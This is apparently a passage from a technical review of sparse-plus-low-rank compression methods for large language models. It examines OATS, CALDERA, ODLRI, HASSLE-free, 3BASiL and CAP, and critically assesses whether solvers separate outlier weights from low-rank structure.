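Cho and colleagues propose a third starting point, outlier-driven low-rank initialization (ODLRI). They rank input channels by their total squared activation and pick the top few (16 of 4,096 when L has rank 256). They fit L to reproduce the layer's output from those channels as closely as possible, quantize what remains, and then run CALDERA's alternating updates as before.

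The weights that multiply these 16 channels fill 16 columns. SpQR's map also shows sensitive columns linked to outlier features, and SpQR stores many such weights in S. Robust PCA would tend to put the 16 columns in S too, because full columns of Gaussian entries, like a single such row, have a smaller penalty there than in L. ODLRI puts them in L instead.

The two assignments conflict less than they seem to, because a small set of columns is both sparse and low-rank. Sixteen columns make up 0.4% of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and have rank at most 16. A rank-256 part can represent them exactly and have most of its capacity left over. Cho and colleagues' measurements suggest that the low-rank part L uses this remaining capacity. In one key matrix, L reproduced the output from the selected channels to within 0.1%, and its output from all the other channels was 90% as large as the original.

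With rank 256 and 4-bit factors, ODLRI modestly lowered WikiText2 perplexity, from 6.47 to 6.33 on Llama-2-7B, from 8.70 to 8.12 on Llama-3-8B and from 5.77 to 5.69 on Mistral-7B. Selecting 256 channels instead of 16 left almost no improvement on Llama-2-7B, with a perplexity of 6.46.

However, the original CALDERA paper reports 6.19 for Llama-2-7B at the same rank and precision, which is better than both the 6.47 Cho and colleagues got when they reran CALDERA and the 6.33 they got with ODLRI. On Llama-3-8B, the original paper's 8.22 is only slightly worse than ODLRI's 8.12. Cho and colleagues' comparison is fair within their own setup, but it does not establish that ODLRI beats the best version of CALDERA.

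It is also unclear which columns ODLRI selects, because Cho and colleagues keep CALDERA's Hadamard transform and do not say whether they choose the channels before or after applying it. If they choose them afterwards, each "channel" mixes all the model's input coordinates, and the selected columns no longer correspond to the outlier features that SpQR found.

### When opposite assignments both work

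A quantizer can store sensitive weights in a sparse part, in a low-rank part or, after rotation, in the quantized matrix with the other weights. All three greatly reduce the damage from low-bit rounding. A drop in perplexity after isolating outliers in S is therefore weak evidence that they form a separate component. It shows that the outliers needed to be represented more accurately, and a sparse matrix is one of several ways to do that.

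The reported results differ across the three approaches. On LLaMA-2-13B at about 2 bits, SqueezeLLM with 0.1% of the weights in S raised perplexity by 75% over the uncompressed model (from 4.88 to 8.56), QuIP# by 33% (from 4.57 to 6.06), and CALDERA, at 2.32 bits, by 18% (from 4.57 to 5.41). But the evaluations differed, as the two uncompressed scores show, and QuIP# also has a better rounding scheme. A fair test would fix the model, the bit budget and the rounding scheme, and change only where the sensitive weights go.

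The evidence that a small set of inputs needs special care is stronger than the evidence that the corresponding weights belong in S. The results do not show that outliers are unreal or interchangeable with other weights. SpQR and ODLRI store sensitive columns in different places, but both rely on the size of a layer's inputs to find them, and ODLRI lost its advantage when it was extended to 256 channels.

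## OATS: a sparse plus low-rank approximation of whole transformers

*OATS*, which Stephen Zhang and Vardan Papyan of the University of Toronto released in 2024 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, replaces each linear layer in a transformer's blocks with S + L, as in robust PCA. It discards the remainder without any retraining, whereas SpQR, SqueezeLLM and CALDERA keep a quantized matrix that absorbs whatever their other part leaves out. The accuracy of the compressed model therefore measures how well S and L alone can replace the trained weights.

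### Alternating thresholding

Convex robust PCA sets a price for each part and lets the solver decide how large the parts should be. *OATS* fixes both sizes in advance. In its basic form, the problem is

minimize ‖W − S − L‖² subject to rank(L) ≤ r and at most k nonzero entries in S,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The algorithm, alternating thresholding, starts with S = 0 and repeats two steps:

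1. Compute the singular value decomposition of W − S and keep the r largest terms as L.
2. Subtract L from W and keep the k largest entries of the difference, in absolute value, as S.

Each step finds the best choice of one part while the other stays fixed, so the squared error never rises. But the problem is not convex, so the process can settle on a split that is not the best one. Zhang and Papyan ran 80 rounds, by which point accuracy had levelled off. Each round takes about 17 seconds for each of Llama-3-8B's 32 blocks, so 80 rounds take roughly 12 hours on one GPU.

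The first step is ordinary PCA, which Adomaityte and colleagues showed can mistake scattered entries for a signal. This matters less here because L keeps hundreds of directions, so it would still include a signal ranked second. Later rounds can also move the scattered entries to S. The choice of first step has a small effect on the result. When Zhang and Papyan began with the sparse step instead, the perplexity of a compressed Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter open model from Microsoft, rose from 11.50 to 11.72. They did not report how much S and L differed between the two runs.

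In practice, OATS keeps the same number of entries in every row of S instead of the k largest in the whole matrix. This raised Phi-3 Mini's score on MMLU from 64.4% to 65.8%. With this per-row limit, S can hold a band of large weights along one column, which adds only one entry to each row, but a band that fills a whole row exceeds the limit, and OATS discards the excess unless L represents it.

### A 4,096 by 4,096 layer at half its size

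The user of OATS chooses a compression rate ρ, the share of stored numbers to remove, and a rank ratio κ, the share of the remaining numbers that belong to L. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, a rank-r part takes r(m + n) numbers, which gives

r = κ(1 − ρ)mn/(m + n) and k = (1 − κ)(1 − ρ)mn.

With ρ = 50% and κ = 30%, the rank r for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is 0.15 × 2,048, which rounds to 307. The factors of L contain about 2.5 million numbers, or 15% of the original count. S keeps 5.87 million nonzero entries, or 35%.

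An S of this size is much larger than the sparse parts of SpQR and SqueezeLLM, which typically hold 1% of the weights or less. The entries beyond four standard deviations that Dewage and colleagues counted in an average LLaMA-3-8B query matrix would make up less than 0.5% of S, even if S included all of them. In a pure Gaussian matrix, a sparse part holding 35% of the entries would include everything beyond about 0.93 standard deviations. Nearly all of S therefore consists of ordinary weights rather than outliers, so deleting S from a layer is a very different test from deleting a few extreme weights.

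Whether a low-rank part is worth its storage depends on the matrix. For the Gaussian matrix, keeping the largest half of the entries, with no L, leaves 7% of the sum of squares unexplained. One round of alternating thresholding with the sizes above leaves about 13%, because the top 307 singular terms capture only a quarter of the sum of squares. Later rounds would reduce this error. If L helps in a trained model, the matrix that OATS decomposes probably has directions much stronger than those of a random matrix.

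### Scaling by the size of the inputs

The matrix that OATS decomposes is not W itself. Before the first round, OATS multiplies each column of W by the size of the input coordinate it receives. If the rows of X are the calibration inputs, the scaling matrix is

D = √diag(XᵀX),

so each diagonal entry is proportional to the root mean square of one input. The algorithm fits S + L to WD, then multiplies both parts by D⁻¹ to undo the scaling. Because D is diagonal, this leaves the zeros of S in place and does not raise the rank of L.

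Suppose one row has weights 0.10 and 0.02, and their inputs have root mean squares of 1 and 20. The scaled weights are 0.10 and 0.40. If the inputs are uncorrelated, dropping the 0.10 weight adds 0.01 to the average squared output error, while dropping the 0.02 weight adds 0.16. Fitting WD therefore minimizes the layer's output error if the inputs are uncorrelated. SpQR and *3BASiL* (2026), a later solver for the sparse plus low-rank problem, also use the correlations between inputs. Zhang and Papyan chose the simpler objective partly because earlier pruning work had found that minimizing the full output error can harm models with outlier features.

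When κ is zero, L disappears and OATS reduces to a single thresholding step that keeps the weights with the largest product of magnitude and input size in each row. Wanda, an earlier pruning method, uses the same rule, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of allocating part of the budget to L.

Zhang and Papyan tested the scaling on Phi-3 Mini at 40% compression with a rank ratio of 20%:

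| Version | MMLU accuracy | Average of eight other tasks | WikiText2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 65.31% | 68.22% | 18.34 |
| Scaling used for L only | 65.22% | 71.01% | 12.49 |
| Scaling used for both parts | 65.84% | 70.71% | 11.50 |

The uncompressed model has a perplexity of 9.50, so scaling removes about three-quarters of the increase in perplexity caused by decomposing the raw weights. Scaling changes the MMLU score by only about half a point, which suggests that perplexity and exam accuracy depend on different things that compression destroys. But the perplexity improvement is large enough to rule out a simple use of robust PCA, which treats the best approximation of W in the Frobenius norm as the best one for the model. The Frobenius error doesn't account for which inputs are large, because W doesn't contain that information.

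Using the scaling only for L keeps most of the perplexity improvement. ODLRI relies on a similar effect when it initializes L from the columns with the largest inputs. A low-rank part can evidently preserve those columns well, although S still does better when its entries are also selected using the inputs.

The extreme input values seem especially important. In another test on Phi-3 Mini at 50% compression, Zhang and Papyan replaced the root mean square with the median absolute value, which ignores rare large values. Perplexity rose from 15.18 to 18.59, worse than Wanda's 17.23, so a poor scaling can outweigh the benefit of the low-rank part.

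Scaling also changes what the low-rank part means. In the Gaussian example, the largest singular value is about 2.56. If one input is 20 times as large as the others, its scaled column has a length of about 0.02 × 64 × 20 = 25.6 and produces a singular spike at about ten times the edge of the bulk. The weights in that column are random, so the spike comes entirely from the inputs. Its right singular vector is also concentrated on one coordinate, which incoherence rules out. The L that OATS returns is therefore not generally the top part of W's singular value decomposition, and a strong direction in L does not imply a singular spike in the trained weights.

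### How accurate the compressed models are

Zhang and Papyan compared OATS with three pruning methods that also need no retraining, using the same 128 calibration sequences of 2,048 tokens for all of them. Besides Wanda, they tested SparseGPT, which adjusts the surviving weights much as GPTQ does, and DSNoT, which revises another method's choice of weights to remove. These are MMLU accuracies at 50% compression, with five worked examples in each prompt:

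| Model | Uncompressed | Best rival | OATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 70.34% | 54.57% (Wanda) | 59.99% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 76.78% | 69.76% (Wanda) | 72.28% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.97% | 53.60% (SparseGPT) | 56.46% |
| Llama-3-70B | 79.63% | 72.76% (DSNoT) | 74.79% |

OATS outperformed the pruning methods on all four models, but still scored 4 to 10 points below the uncompressed originals. On Llama-3-8B, its loss was about a quarter smaller than SparseGPT's. The MMLU scores cover only ten of the exam's 57 subjects, according to an appendix, so they are not comparable with results on the full exam. The advantage over pruning was smaller at milder compression, and on Llama-3-70B at 30% compression OATS scored below Wanda. On Qwen-2.5-3B at 50%, it beat SparseGPT by 1.4 points on MMLU, but the two had almost identical perplexity.

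The main perplexity table lists 10.17 for uncompressed Llama-3-8B, but 9.59 for OATS at 30% compression and 9.24 at 40%. The competing methods also appear to improve the model at those rates. Removing more than a third of a model's weights is unlikely to make it better at predicting text, and the accuracy scores show no comparable gain. Something probably went wrong in that evaluation, but the paper does not explain the result.

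A second table in the appendix uses a different way of splitting and counting the text, and there the uncompressed model comes out best, as expected:

| Llama-3-8B | 30% compression | 40% compression | 50% compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 6.03 | 6.69 | 8.79 |
| SparseGPT | 6.04 | 6.75 | 8.30 |
| OATS | 5.87 | 6.39 | 7.77 |

The uncompressed model's perplexity in this table is 5.54, the same as in the CALDERA paper, so it is the safer figure to use. At half the original size, OATS raised perplexity by 40% and SparseGPT raised it by 50%.

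The match also allows a rough comparison with quantization. CALDERA reached a perplexity of 8.22 on the same model with 2.4 bits per weight. The compression rate in OATS counts only the stored numbers, not the positions of the nonzero entries in S. With 16-bit numbers and one extra bit per position to mark the nonzero entries, half-size OATS takes about 9 bits per weight. It needs nearly four times as much storage as CALDERA for a slightly better perplexity. On their own, a sparse part and a low-rank part store a trained matrix inefficiently, presumably because the bulk contains information that neither part represents compactly. Quantizing the numbers in S and L would narrow the gap.

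Speed is a better argument for the format. On a CPU at 40% compression, models compressed with OATS generated single tokens 1.37 times as fast as models compressed with ordinary pruning, because the low-rank factors are small dense matrices. The two ran at the same speed when the input was 256 tokens long.

### How much of the matrix belongs in L?

Zhang and Papyan report the best results at rank ratios of 25–30%, with lower accuracy at higher ratios. They used 25% for Phi-3 and 30% for Llama-3, though the choice seems to matter less for Llama-3-8B in further runs in an appendix. The table adds Wanda as the case with no low-rank part and gives the sizes that each ratio produces for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at 50% compression.

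| Rank ratio | Rank of L | Share of entries in S | MMLU accuracy | Average of eight other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Wanda) | 0 | 50% | 49.83% | 63.27% |
| 10% | 102 | 45% | 56.46% | 65.33% |
| 20% | about 205 | 40% | 56.07% | 65.51% |
| 30% | 307 | 35% | 56.46% | 65.71% |

The first hundred or so ranks provide the whole gain on MMLU and most of the gain on the other tasks. This is good evidence that the scaled matrices of Llama-3-8B have strong directions that entrywise pruning represents badly. Tripling the rank of L from there, while removing 1.7 million entries from S, has almost no effect on accuracy. On Phi-3 Mini, the ratio mattered a little more, with MMLU scores between 58.0% and 60.0% for ratios from 10% to 30%.

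If a trained matrix were really a low-rank part plus a sparse part, one rank should score clearly best. The scores are flat, so the two parts look more like storage formats that can substitute for each other over a wide range of ranks. There could still be a small, well-defined set of important directions within the first hundred, but we cannot tell from the accuracy figures where it would end.

Some graphics processors run faster when the nonzero entries in S follow a regular pattern, so Zhang and Papyan also tried an S with only two nonzero entries in every group of eight. At 50% compression, this leaves half the budget for L, or a rank of 512 in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The larger L made up for much of the restriction on S, and OATS scored 6.3 points higher on Phi-3 Mini and 9.2 points higher on Llama-3-8B than pruning methods that kept two entries in every four.

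### Vision models with only one part

Zhang and Papyan also tried to find out what each part does. They compressed ViT-Base, an image classifier with 86.6 million parameters, by 50% with a rank ratio of 20%. At these settings, each 768 by 768 attention matrix has an L of rank 38 and an S with 40% of its entries nonzero. They then ran the model with every S set to zero, and again with every L set to zero.

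The OATS paper uses attention rollout to examine which parts of an image each version used. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. Rollout combines the attention maps of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final representation, but it leaves out most of what the MLPs and value projections do.

The resulting heat maps often highlight different regions. Zhang and Papyan report that in some images, one part (commonly S) covers the subject and the other covers the background. In others, the two parts cover different features of the same subject, or different subjects. They compare the subject-and-background pattern with classical robust PCA and say that explaining the maps requires further investigation.

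The evidence that S and L have different visual functions is weak. Zhang and Papyan show selected photographs from a standard collection but do not say how they chose them or how often each pattern occurs. Together, the three patterns cover most of the ways two heat maps of a photograph could differ, so it is hard to say what result would have counted against the idea. The appendix adds only that they averaged the maps over attention heads and discarded the lowest 40% of attention values, which sharpens the contrast between regions.

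The main text and appendices also lack a control. Setting S or L to zero in every layer damages the network badly, and two differently damaged networks would probably attend to different regions whichever weights they had lost. A researcher could test this by randomly dividing the compressed weights into two parts the same sizes as S and L and comparing those heat maps too. The complete compressed model is 78.8% accurate, but the paper doesn't report the accuracy of S or L alone. If either one can no longer classify images by itself, its heat maps are weak evidence of what its weights did in the working model.

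The resemblance to surveillance video is also weaker than it looks. Candès and colleagues decomposed a matrix of pixels, so the moving people appeared directly as entries of S. OATS decomposes weight matrices, whose entries don't correspond to regions of an image. The weights in the sparse-only model are also corrections to L rather than the original trained values.

### Attention sinks in a language model

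*OATS* contains no such experiment on language models, but Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) ran one in a follow-up, *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*. They studied attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention from many later tokens, often without carrying much meaning. They compressed Phi-3 Medium by 50% with OATS and then set L to zero in the query, key and value matrices of layer 2. In the attention head they display, the sinks were present in both the original and the compressed model but disappeared once L was set to zero.

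This result is more specific than the heat maps because the change affects one layer and removes a recognizable behaviour. It shows that the sinks in that head depend on L, but they may also depend on S, since Zhang and colleagues did not report the opposite test, with S removed and L kept. They also show only one head for this experiment, and S, which remains when L is removed, is again a set of corrections rather than a pruned version of the original weights.

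Zhang and Papyan (2025), in *Low-Rank Is Required for Pruning LLMs*, compare OATS with the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT in a head of layer 36. The original and OATS models both had an attention sink there, but the pruned models lost it. Zhang and Papyan conclude that pruning damages models because it fails to preserve a low-rank structure that sinks need.

Pruning can weaken such a structure without destroying it, though. Deleting half of the matrix's entries at random halves the strength of the spread spike from the background example but shrinks the bulk only by a factor of √2, so the spike's relative strength θ falls from 3 to 2.1. That is still well above the threshold of 1, and the squared overlap with the original direction falls only from 0.89 to 0.78. Only a spike with θ below about 1.4 before pruning would disappear into the bulk. Losing weak directions and blurring strong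 ones could still explain the missing sink, but one head is not enough evidence to justify the word "required".

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether losing sinks harms few-shot learning, in which a prompt includes solved examples. Without examples, Phi-3 Medium had similar MMLU scores whether they compressed it with OATS, Wanda or SparseGPT. As they added up to five examples, the OATS model scored higher than the other two, and the SparseGPT model did not improve. The similar scores without examples make it less likely that OATS had an advantage because it preserved the model better overall. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the sinks, because the three methods also change many other things in the network.

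Their theoretical argument uses a tiny attention model that averages the numbers after a separator token. They prove that, with suitable weights, the separator becomes a sink and marks the numbers that follow it, so that the second layer averages only those. The theorem doesn't rule out solutions that work differently. In this construction, the first layer's value matrix has one nonzero entry, which makes it both sparse and rank one. This is the ambiguous case from robust PCA, so the example cannot show whether the mechanism belongs in S or in L.

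## Later sparse plus low-rank solvers and whether they agree on the split

OATS weights each column of a matrix by the size of its input but ignores how the inputs vary together. Later solvers account for these correlations and usually degrade the model less. But a solver can compress better without finding the sparse and low-rank parts any more reliably.

### From weights to layer outputs

Makni, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *HASSLE-free*, fit S + L to a layer's outputs instead of its weights. If the rows of X are the calibration inputs, they minimize

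‖(W − S − L)Xᵀ‖²

with limits on the rank of L and on the nonzero entries of S. The inputs affect this error only through H = XᵀX, the matrix that SpQR also uses. Its diagonal entries measure the size of each input, and the others measure how pairs of inputs vary together. Makni and colleagues show that OATS solves the same problem with every off-diagonal entry set to zero. Replacing H with the identity matrix gives the plain weight error, ‖W − S − L‖².

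OATS ignores correlations between inputs. In the SpQR example, the product of the two inputs averages 0.9. If compression changes one weight by 0.1 and the other by −0.1, the errors mostly cancel, and the average squared output error is 0.002. If both weights change by 0.1, the error is 0.038, but OATS scores both cases as 0.02.

HASSLE-free alternates between updating S and L for 80 rounds, as OATS does. It computes S with SparseGPT, which uses all of H. It writes L as a product of two thin matrices and adjusts them by gradient descent, with one initialized to zero and the other randomly.

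The main tests used 2:4 sparsity, which allows at most two nonzero weights in each group of four. With a 2:4 sparse part and a rank-64 L, Llama-3-8B's WikiText2 perplexity was 12.66 with HASSLE-free and 14.42 with OATS, compared with 6.14 for the uncompressed model. When Makni and colleagues allowed three nonzero weights in every eight and used the rest of a 50% budget for L, the scores were almost equal, at 11.36 for HASSLE-free and 11.43 for OATS. With two in every eight and a larger L, OATS was slightly better, at 14.54 against 15.03. On this measure, using the correlations clearly helped only when L was small.

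### 3BASiL: three blocks of variables

An alternating solver has to choose a sparse pattern in each round before it can refit L. *3BASiL* (NeurIPS 2025) relaxes this requirement by keeping two copies of the sparse part: S, which can have nonzero entries anywhere, and D, which must obey the sparsity limit. A penalty ρ on the difference between them grows over the rounds and pushes them to match.

With H now equal to XᵀX + λI, where the small λ keeps the result close to the original weights, each round has four steps:

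1. Set S to [(W − L)H + ρD − V](H + ρI)⁻¹, which balances the output error against the distance from D.
2. Multiply W − S by H^(1/2), keep the r largest singular terms, and multiply by H^(−1/2) to get a new L.
3. Keep the largest entries of S + V/ρ, up to the sparsity limit, as the new D.
4. Add ρ(S − D) to V, which accumulates the disagreement between the two copies.

The three blocks are S, L and D. The solver accepts the new L only if the change in L is at most a fixed multiple of the change in S.

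*3BASiL* proves that S and L converge if the penalty ρ grows fast enough for the sum of 1/ρ over all rounds to be finite. Each change is then at most C/ρ, where ρ comes from an earlier round and the constant C depends on the starting point. The theorem does not guarantee that the limit has the lowest possible error or that different starting points lead to the same limit.

A second stage, called transformer matching, adjusts the values in all of a transformer block's layers together to bring the block's output as close as possible to the original. The positions of the nonzero weights and the rank of each L stay fixed. This stage can correct errors that are small in each layer but add up across several. The solver then compresses the next block using the corrected outputs.

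The table gives results for Llama-3-8B with 2:4 sparsity and rank 64. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, S keeps 50% of the weights, and L adds parameters equal to about 3% of the full matrix. ALPS is a pruning method that, like SparseGPT, uses all of H.

| Method | WikiText2 perplexity | Average accuracy on eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OATS | 14.76 | 57.0% |
| HASSLE-free with SparseGPT | 12.38 | 60.7% |
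| HASSLE-free with ALPS | 11.38 | 61.6% |
| 3BASiL | 11.23 | 62.8% |
| 3BASiL with transformer matching | 9.78 | 63.3% |
| Uncompressed | 6.14 | 70.0% |

The HASSLE-free rows use a faster version that computes L exactly instead of by gradient descent. The three-block solver lowered perplexity by only 0.15 compared with the better of them, and transformer matching lowered it by another 1.45. The 1.45 gain may come from better values at fixed positions, from the solver choosing different positions in later blocks because their inputs have changed, or from both. Perplexity alone therefore does not show whether a solver has found better positions.

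With a looser budget, the solvers reach more similar perplexities. When S could keep any half of the weights and L had rank 128, perplexity was 7.78 with OATS, 7.77 with HASSLE-free using SparseGPT, and 7.47 with 3BASiL.

### Robust PCA on the weights of a language model

Zhou, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Compression with Global Rank and Sparsity Optimization*, return to the convex form of robust PCA. Their method, CAP, first splits each matrix into S and L without a size limit. It then selects which entries of S and which singular directions of L to keep across the whole model.

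For this second stage, CAP gives every entry and every direction a probability of being kept. It samples selections, runs the calibration text through each resulting model, and raises the probabilities of entries and directions that appeared in selections with below-average loss. At the end, it keeps those with the highest probabilities. In an m by n matrix, keeping an entry uses one parameter of the budget and keeping a direction uses m + n. The selection can leave some layers with a higher rank or more entries than others.

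The method updates billions of probabilities from a single loss value per sample, so the estimates for individual weights must be very noisy. The paper is also unclear about how long this stage runs, giving 3 iterations in one place and about a thousand updates in another. The choice of individual entries may be partly arbitrary.

The first stage gives a more direct test of separation. Zhou and colleagues list the density of S and the rank of L for four values of λ, the price of S relative to L:

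| λ | Share of entries in S | Rank of L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 99.9% | 1,512 |
| Default, 1 over the square root of the longer side | 59% | 2,109 |
| 0.008 | 47% | 2,174 |
| 0.8 | 0.1% | 3,188 |

None of these settings gives both a really sparse part and a really low-rank part. The paper does not name the model behind the table, but if the matrix were 4,096 by 4,096, the default split would take about 27 million numbers to store, 1.6 times as many as the original. Zhou and colleagues call this setting balanced and treat the result as a pool of candidates for the second stage, not as a compressed matrix.

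The figures also cannot all come from solutions of the convex problem. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the sum of the absolute entries of L is at most 4,096 times its nuclear norm. With λ = 0.00008, moving all of L into S would therefore add at most 0.33 to the objective for every 1 it removed. The optimal L is therefore zero, whatever the weights are, but the table lists a rank of 1,512. The solver had probably not converged, since Zhou and colleagues use only a few iterations. The default row also looks out of order, because the default λ would be about 0.016 for a matrix this size, which should make S sparser than at 0.008.

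After CAP's second stage, S and L differ from the ones robust PCA found. At 50% compression, S is about 85% zeros and the ranks are between 200 and 800. If the density of S started near the table's 59%, CAP removed roughly three-quarters of its nonzero entries, along with most of the directions in L.

### Does removing large entries lower the rank?

If a trained matrix were a low-rank matrix plus some large entries, removing those entries should leave a nearly low-rank matrix. Taken at face value, the CAP table supports this only weakly. Increasing the share of entries in S from 0.1% to 47% lowered the rank of L by about a third, but the rank stayed above 2,000. The entries in S are also not simply the largest, because robust PCA puts the entries that L fits badly into S.

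Kumar and Gupta (2025), in *Hierarchical Sparse Plus Low Rank Compression of LLM*, move the largest 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights by magnitude into S and apply a singular value decomposition to the rest, either as a whole or in blocks. The block version cuts the matrix into quarters and approximates the two off-diagonal quarters at low rank. It then repeats this on each diagonal quarter, halving the rank each time. Before cutting, it reorders the rows and columns to gather large weights near the diagonal, where the approximation affects them least.

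Kumar and Gupta expect the remainder to be more compressible, but they assume this rather than measure a drop in rank. They tested the method on the query, key and value matrices of LLaMA-7B. With 30% of the entries in S and an outer rank of 512, they report a perplexity of 1.64 on WikiText, which they describe as better than the uncompressed model. Other papers report a WikiText2 perplexity of 5.68 for the uncompressed model, so Kumar and Gupta probably calculated perplexity differently, and their figure can't be compared with results for other methods.

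The Gaussian matrix from the background gives a reason to doubt the premise. Removing its largest 30% of entries removes 78% of the sum of squares. The remaining entries are still independent and centred on zero, so every singular value shrinks by about the same factor, 0.47, and the bulk of the spectrum keeps its shape. A rank-256 approximation then leaves a smaller absolute error, but it captures the same share of the remainder as it did of the original matrix.

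Removing the largest entries can even hide a real low-rank part. Suppose the matrix also contains the spread spike, with a relative strength θ of 3. The spike pushes some entries slightly further from zero, which makes them more likely to cross the threshold and end up in S. The remainder keeps only 22% of the spike's strength but 47% of the bulk's width, so θ falls to about 1.4. The squared overlap between the top singular vectors and the true direction falls from 0.89 to 0.49. Removing only the largest 1% of entries lowers θ only slightly, to about 2.9.

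Bands of large weights, which are both sparse and low-rank, behave differently. In the background example, a row shifted by three standard deviations creates a singular spike, and removing the largest 30% of entries removes nearly the whole row and the spike with it. Dewage and colleagues found many such bands in trained attention matrices, so removing large entries may well reduce the number of spikes there. It would do so by moving the bands from L to S, not by uncovering a hidden low-rank remainder.

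### Two parts against one part of the same size

The comparisons in *3BASiL* hold the number of stored weights at half the original and vary how much of it goes to L. These are WikiText2 perplexities for Llama-3-8B, with the ranks worked out for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix:

| Nonzero entries in S | Rank of L | Before transformer matching | After transformer matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in every 8 (ALPS) | 0 | 11.17 | 9.15 |
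| 3 in every 8 (3BASiL) | 256 | 9.29 | 8.69 |
| 2 in every 8 (3BASiL) | 512 | 10.64 | 9.50 |

Giving a quarter of the budget to L lowers perplexity by 1.88 before transformer matching but only by 0.46 afterwards. Transformer matching seems able to make much of the same correction without a low-rank part. With half the budget in L, the refined model is worse than the purely sparse one. A modest low-rank part is still useful, but these results do not suggest that every trained matrix has a large low-rank component that pruning must destroy.

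A low-rank matrix alone does far worse than a sparse and a low-rank matrix together. On LLaMA-7B at 40% compression, Zhou and colleagues report a perplexity of 6.39 for CAP and 8.48 for the best purely low-rank method. At 60%, the perplexities are 7.06 and 14.71. The gap between CAP and pure pruning is much smaller. At 50% compression, CAP scores 6.61 and the best pruning method, BESA, scores 6.86, compared with 5.68 for the original model. Some of CAP's advantage may come from how it allocates the parameter budget across layers rather than from combining sparse and low-rank matrices.

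Li, Ma and Kang (2026), in *SLaB*, found that adding only a low-rank matrix to a pruned one worked poorly. On Llama-2-7B with 2:4 sparsity at 50% compression, average accuracy on four tasks rose from 49.8% with S alone to 51.2% with a rank-16 L. Their method stores the sign of every remaining weight in a matrix B of ones and minus ones and multiplies B entry by entry with a rank-one matrix of magnitudes, which raised accuracy to 58.9%.

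SLaB has a low-rank part, but its approximation to the remainder is usually not low-rank, because multiplying that part entry by entry with a sign matrix can give a matrix of full rank. The method also helps when there is no low-rank structure to find. In the Gaussian matrix, spending a half-size budget on the largest half of the entries leaves 7% of the sum of squares unexplained. Keeping 43.7% of the entries and using the rest of the budget for one sign bit per weight, with a single shared magnitude, leaves less than 3%. SLaB's success therefore suggests that the bulk holds information that is worth storing compactly but that neither a few entries nor a few directions can represent.

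### Do different solvers find the same parts?

These papers do not report how much the nonzero positions of S, or the subspaces of L, overlap across different solvers, starting points or budgets. They therefore do not directly answer the central question of whether solvers find the same split, although some indirect evidence suggests that the split is not unique.

Some methods cannot fully agree on the split because their parts differ in size. At 50% compression with a rank ratio of 30%, OATS keeps 35% of the entries in S and gives L a rank of 307 in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. CAP keeps about 15% in S, which would leave room for a rank of about 717 if it allocated the budget evenly. At these sizes, at least 57% of the positions in OATS's S would be missing from CAP's. Yet the two methods have similar average accuracy on eight tasks with Llama-3-8B, at 65.7% for OATS and 66.9% for CAP.

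A solver's starting point also slightly changed the perplexity in OATS and changed the entire role of L in CALDERA. Neither result shows how much the positions of the nonzero entries in S would change, but both are reasons to measure it.

Low error cannot settle the matter, because even an exact fit can have several solutions. Consider the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), and suppose S can have one nonzero entry and L must have rank one. All four positions for the entry in S work:

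| Nonzero entry in S | Rows of L |
|---|---|
| 2 in the top left | (1, 1) and (1, 1) |
| −2 in the top right | (3, 3) and (1, 1) |
| −2 in the bottom left | (3, 1) and (3, 1) |
| 2/3 in the bottom right | (3, 1) and (1, 1/3) |

Each split reproduces the matrix exactly, so its output error is zero for every input. Three of the four solutions leave the largest weight, the 3 in the top left, entirely in L. Exact ties like this should be rarer in a large matrix with a strict size limit, but a large matrix also has far more sets of positions to choose from, and many of them could give nearly the same error.

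Fitting outputs instead of weights can make the ambiguity worse. Suppose two inputs to a layer are always equal and their weights are 0.3 and 0.2. Only the sum of the weights affects the output, so S could store 0.5 in either column and zero in the other. Both choices give the same output error, although their weight errors differ. The small λ term in *3BASiL* would favour the first column because that solution is closer to the original weights. Real inputs are rarely identical, but strongly correlated ones create a weaker version of the same problem. So although fitting outputs is better for compression, it is less informative about which weights belong in S.

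The positions in S do not need to be special when a model is trained in this form from the start. SLTrain, a 2024 method, chooses the nonzero positions at random before training and keeps them fixed while it trains their values and a low-rank part. According to *3BASiL*, it reaches accuracy comparable to ordinary training with far fewer parameters. SLoPE, a method in Mozaffari's thesis, trains with a sparse matrix and adds the low-rank part only for the last 1% of training, to recover lost accuracy. In both methods, the designers decide what each part is for, and the network can adapt to that choice during training. OATS and its successors have to work with weights that already exist, so these results don't show that the positions selected by OATS and its successors are arbitrary.

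A direct test would run several solvers on the same matrix with equal limits, repeat each run with different calibration texts and starting points, and compare the solvers' agreement with the level expected by chance. Two random 2:4 patterns share half their positions on average. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the average squared overlap is 1.6%. The test would also need magnitude pruning as a baseline, because any two solvers that favour large weights will share many positions even if neither has separated outliers from the low-rank component.

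## Removing singular components: what the dominant spectral part carries

Different solvers may return different S and L, but a matrix's singular value decomposition is unique, apart from signs, if no two singular values are equal. Researchers can therefore delete chosen singular components from a trained model and measure the damage without relying on a solver. If outlier entries have a distinct role, it should differ from that of the strong singular directions.

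### LASER: one matrix with 1% of its rank

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, replaced a single weight matrix with its best low-rank approximation and left the rest of the model unchanged. They call this LASER (layer-selective rank reduction). For each model and task, they tried the input and output matrices of every MLP, keeping between 1% and 90% of the rank. They chose the best option using a fifth of the data and measured accuracy on the rest.

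| Model | Task | Matrix and layer (from 0) | Rank kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | CounterFact (facts) | MLP input, 27 | 1% | 13.1% | 24.0% |
| GPT-J | HotPotQA (long answers) | MLP input, 27 | 10% | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| GPT-J | Gender from a biography | MLP input, 14 | 1% | 70.9% | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | CounterFact | MLP input, 28 | 5% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
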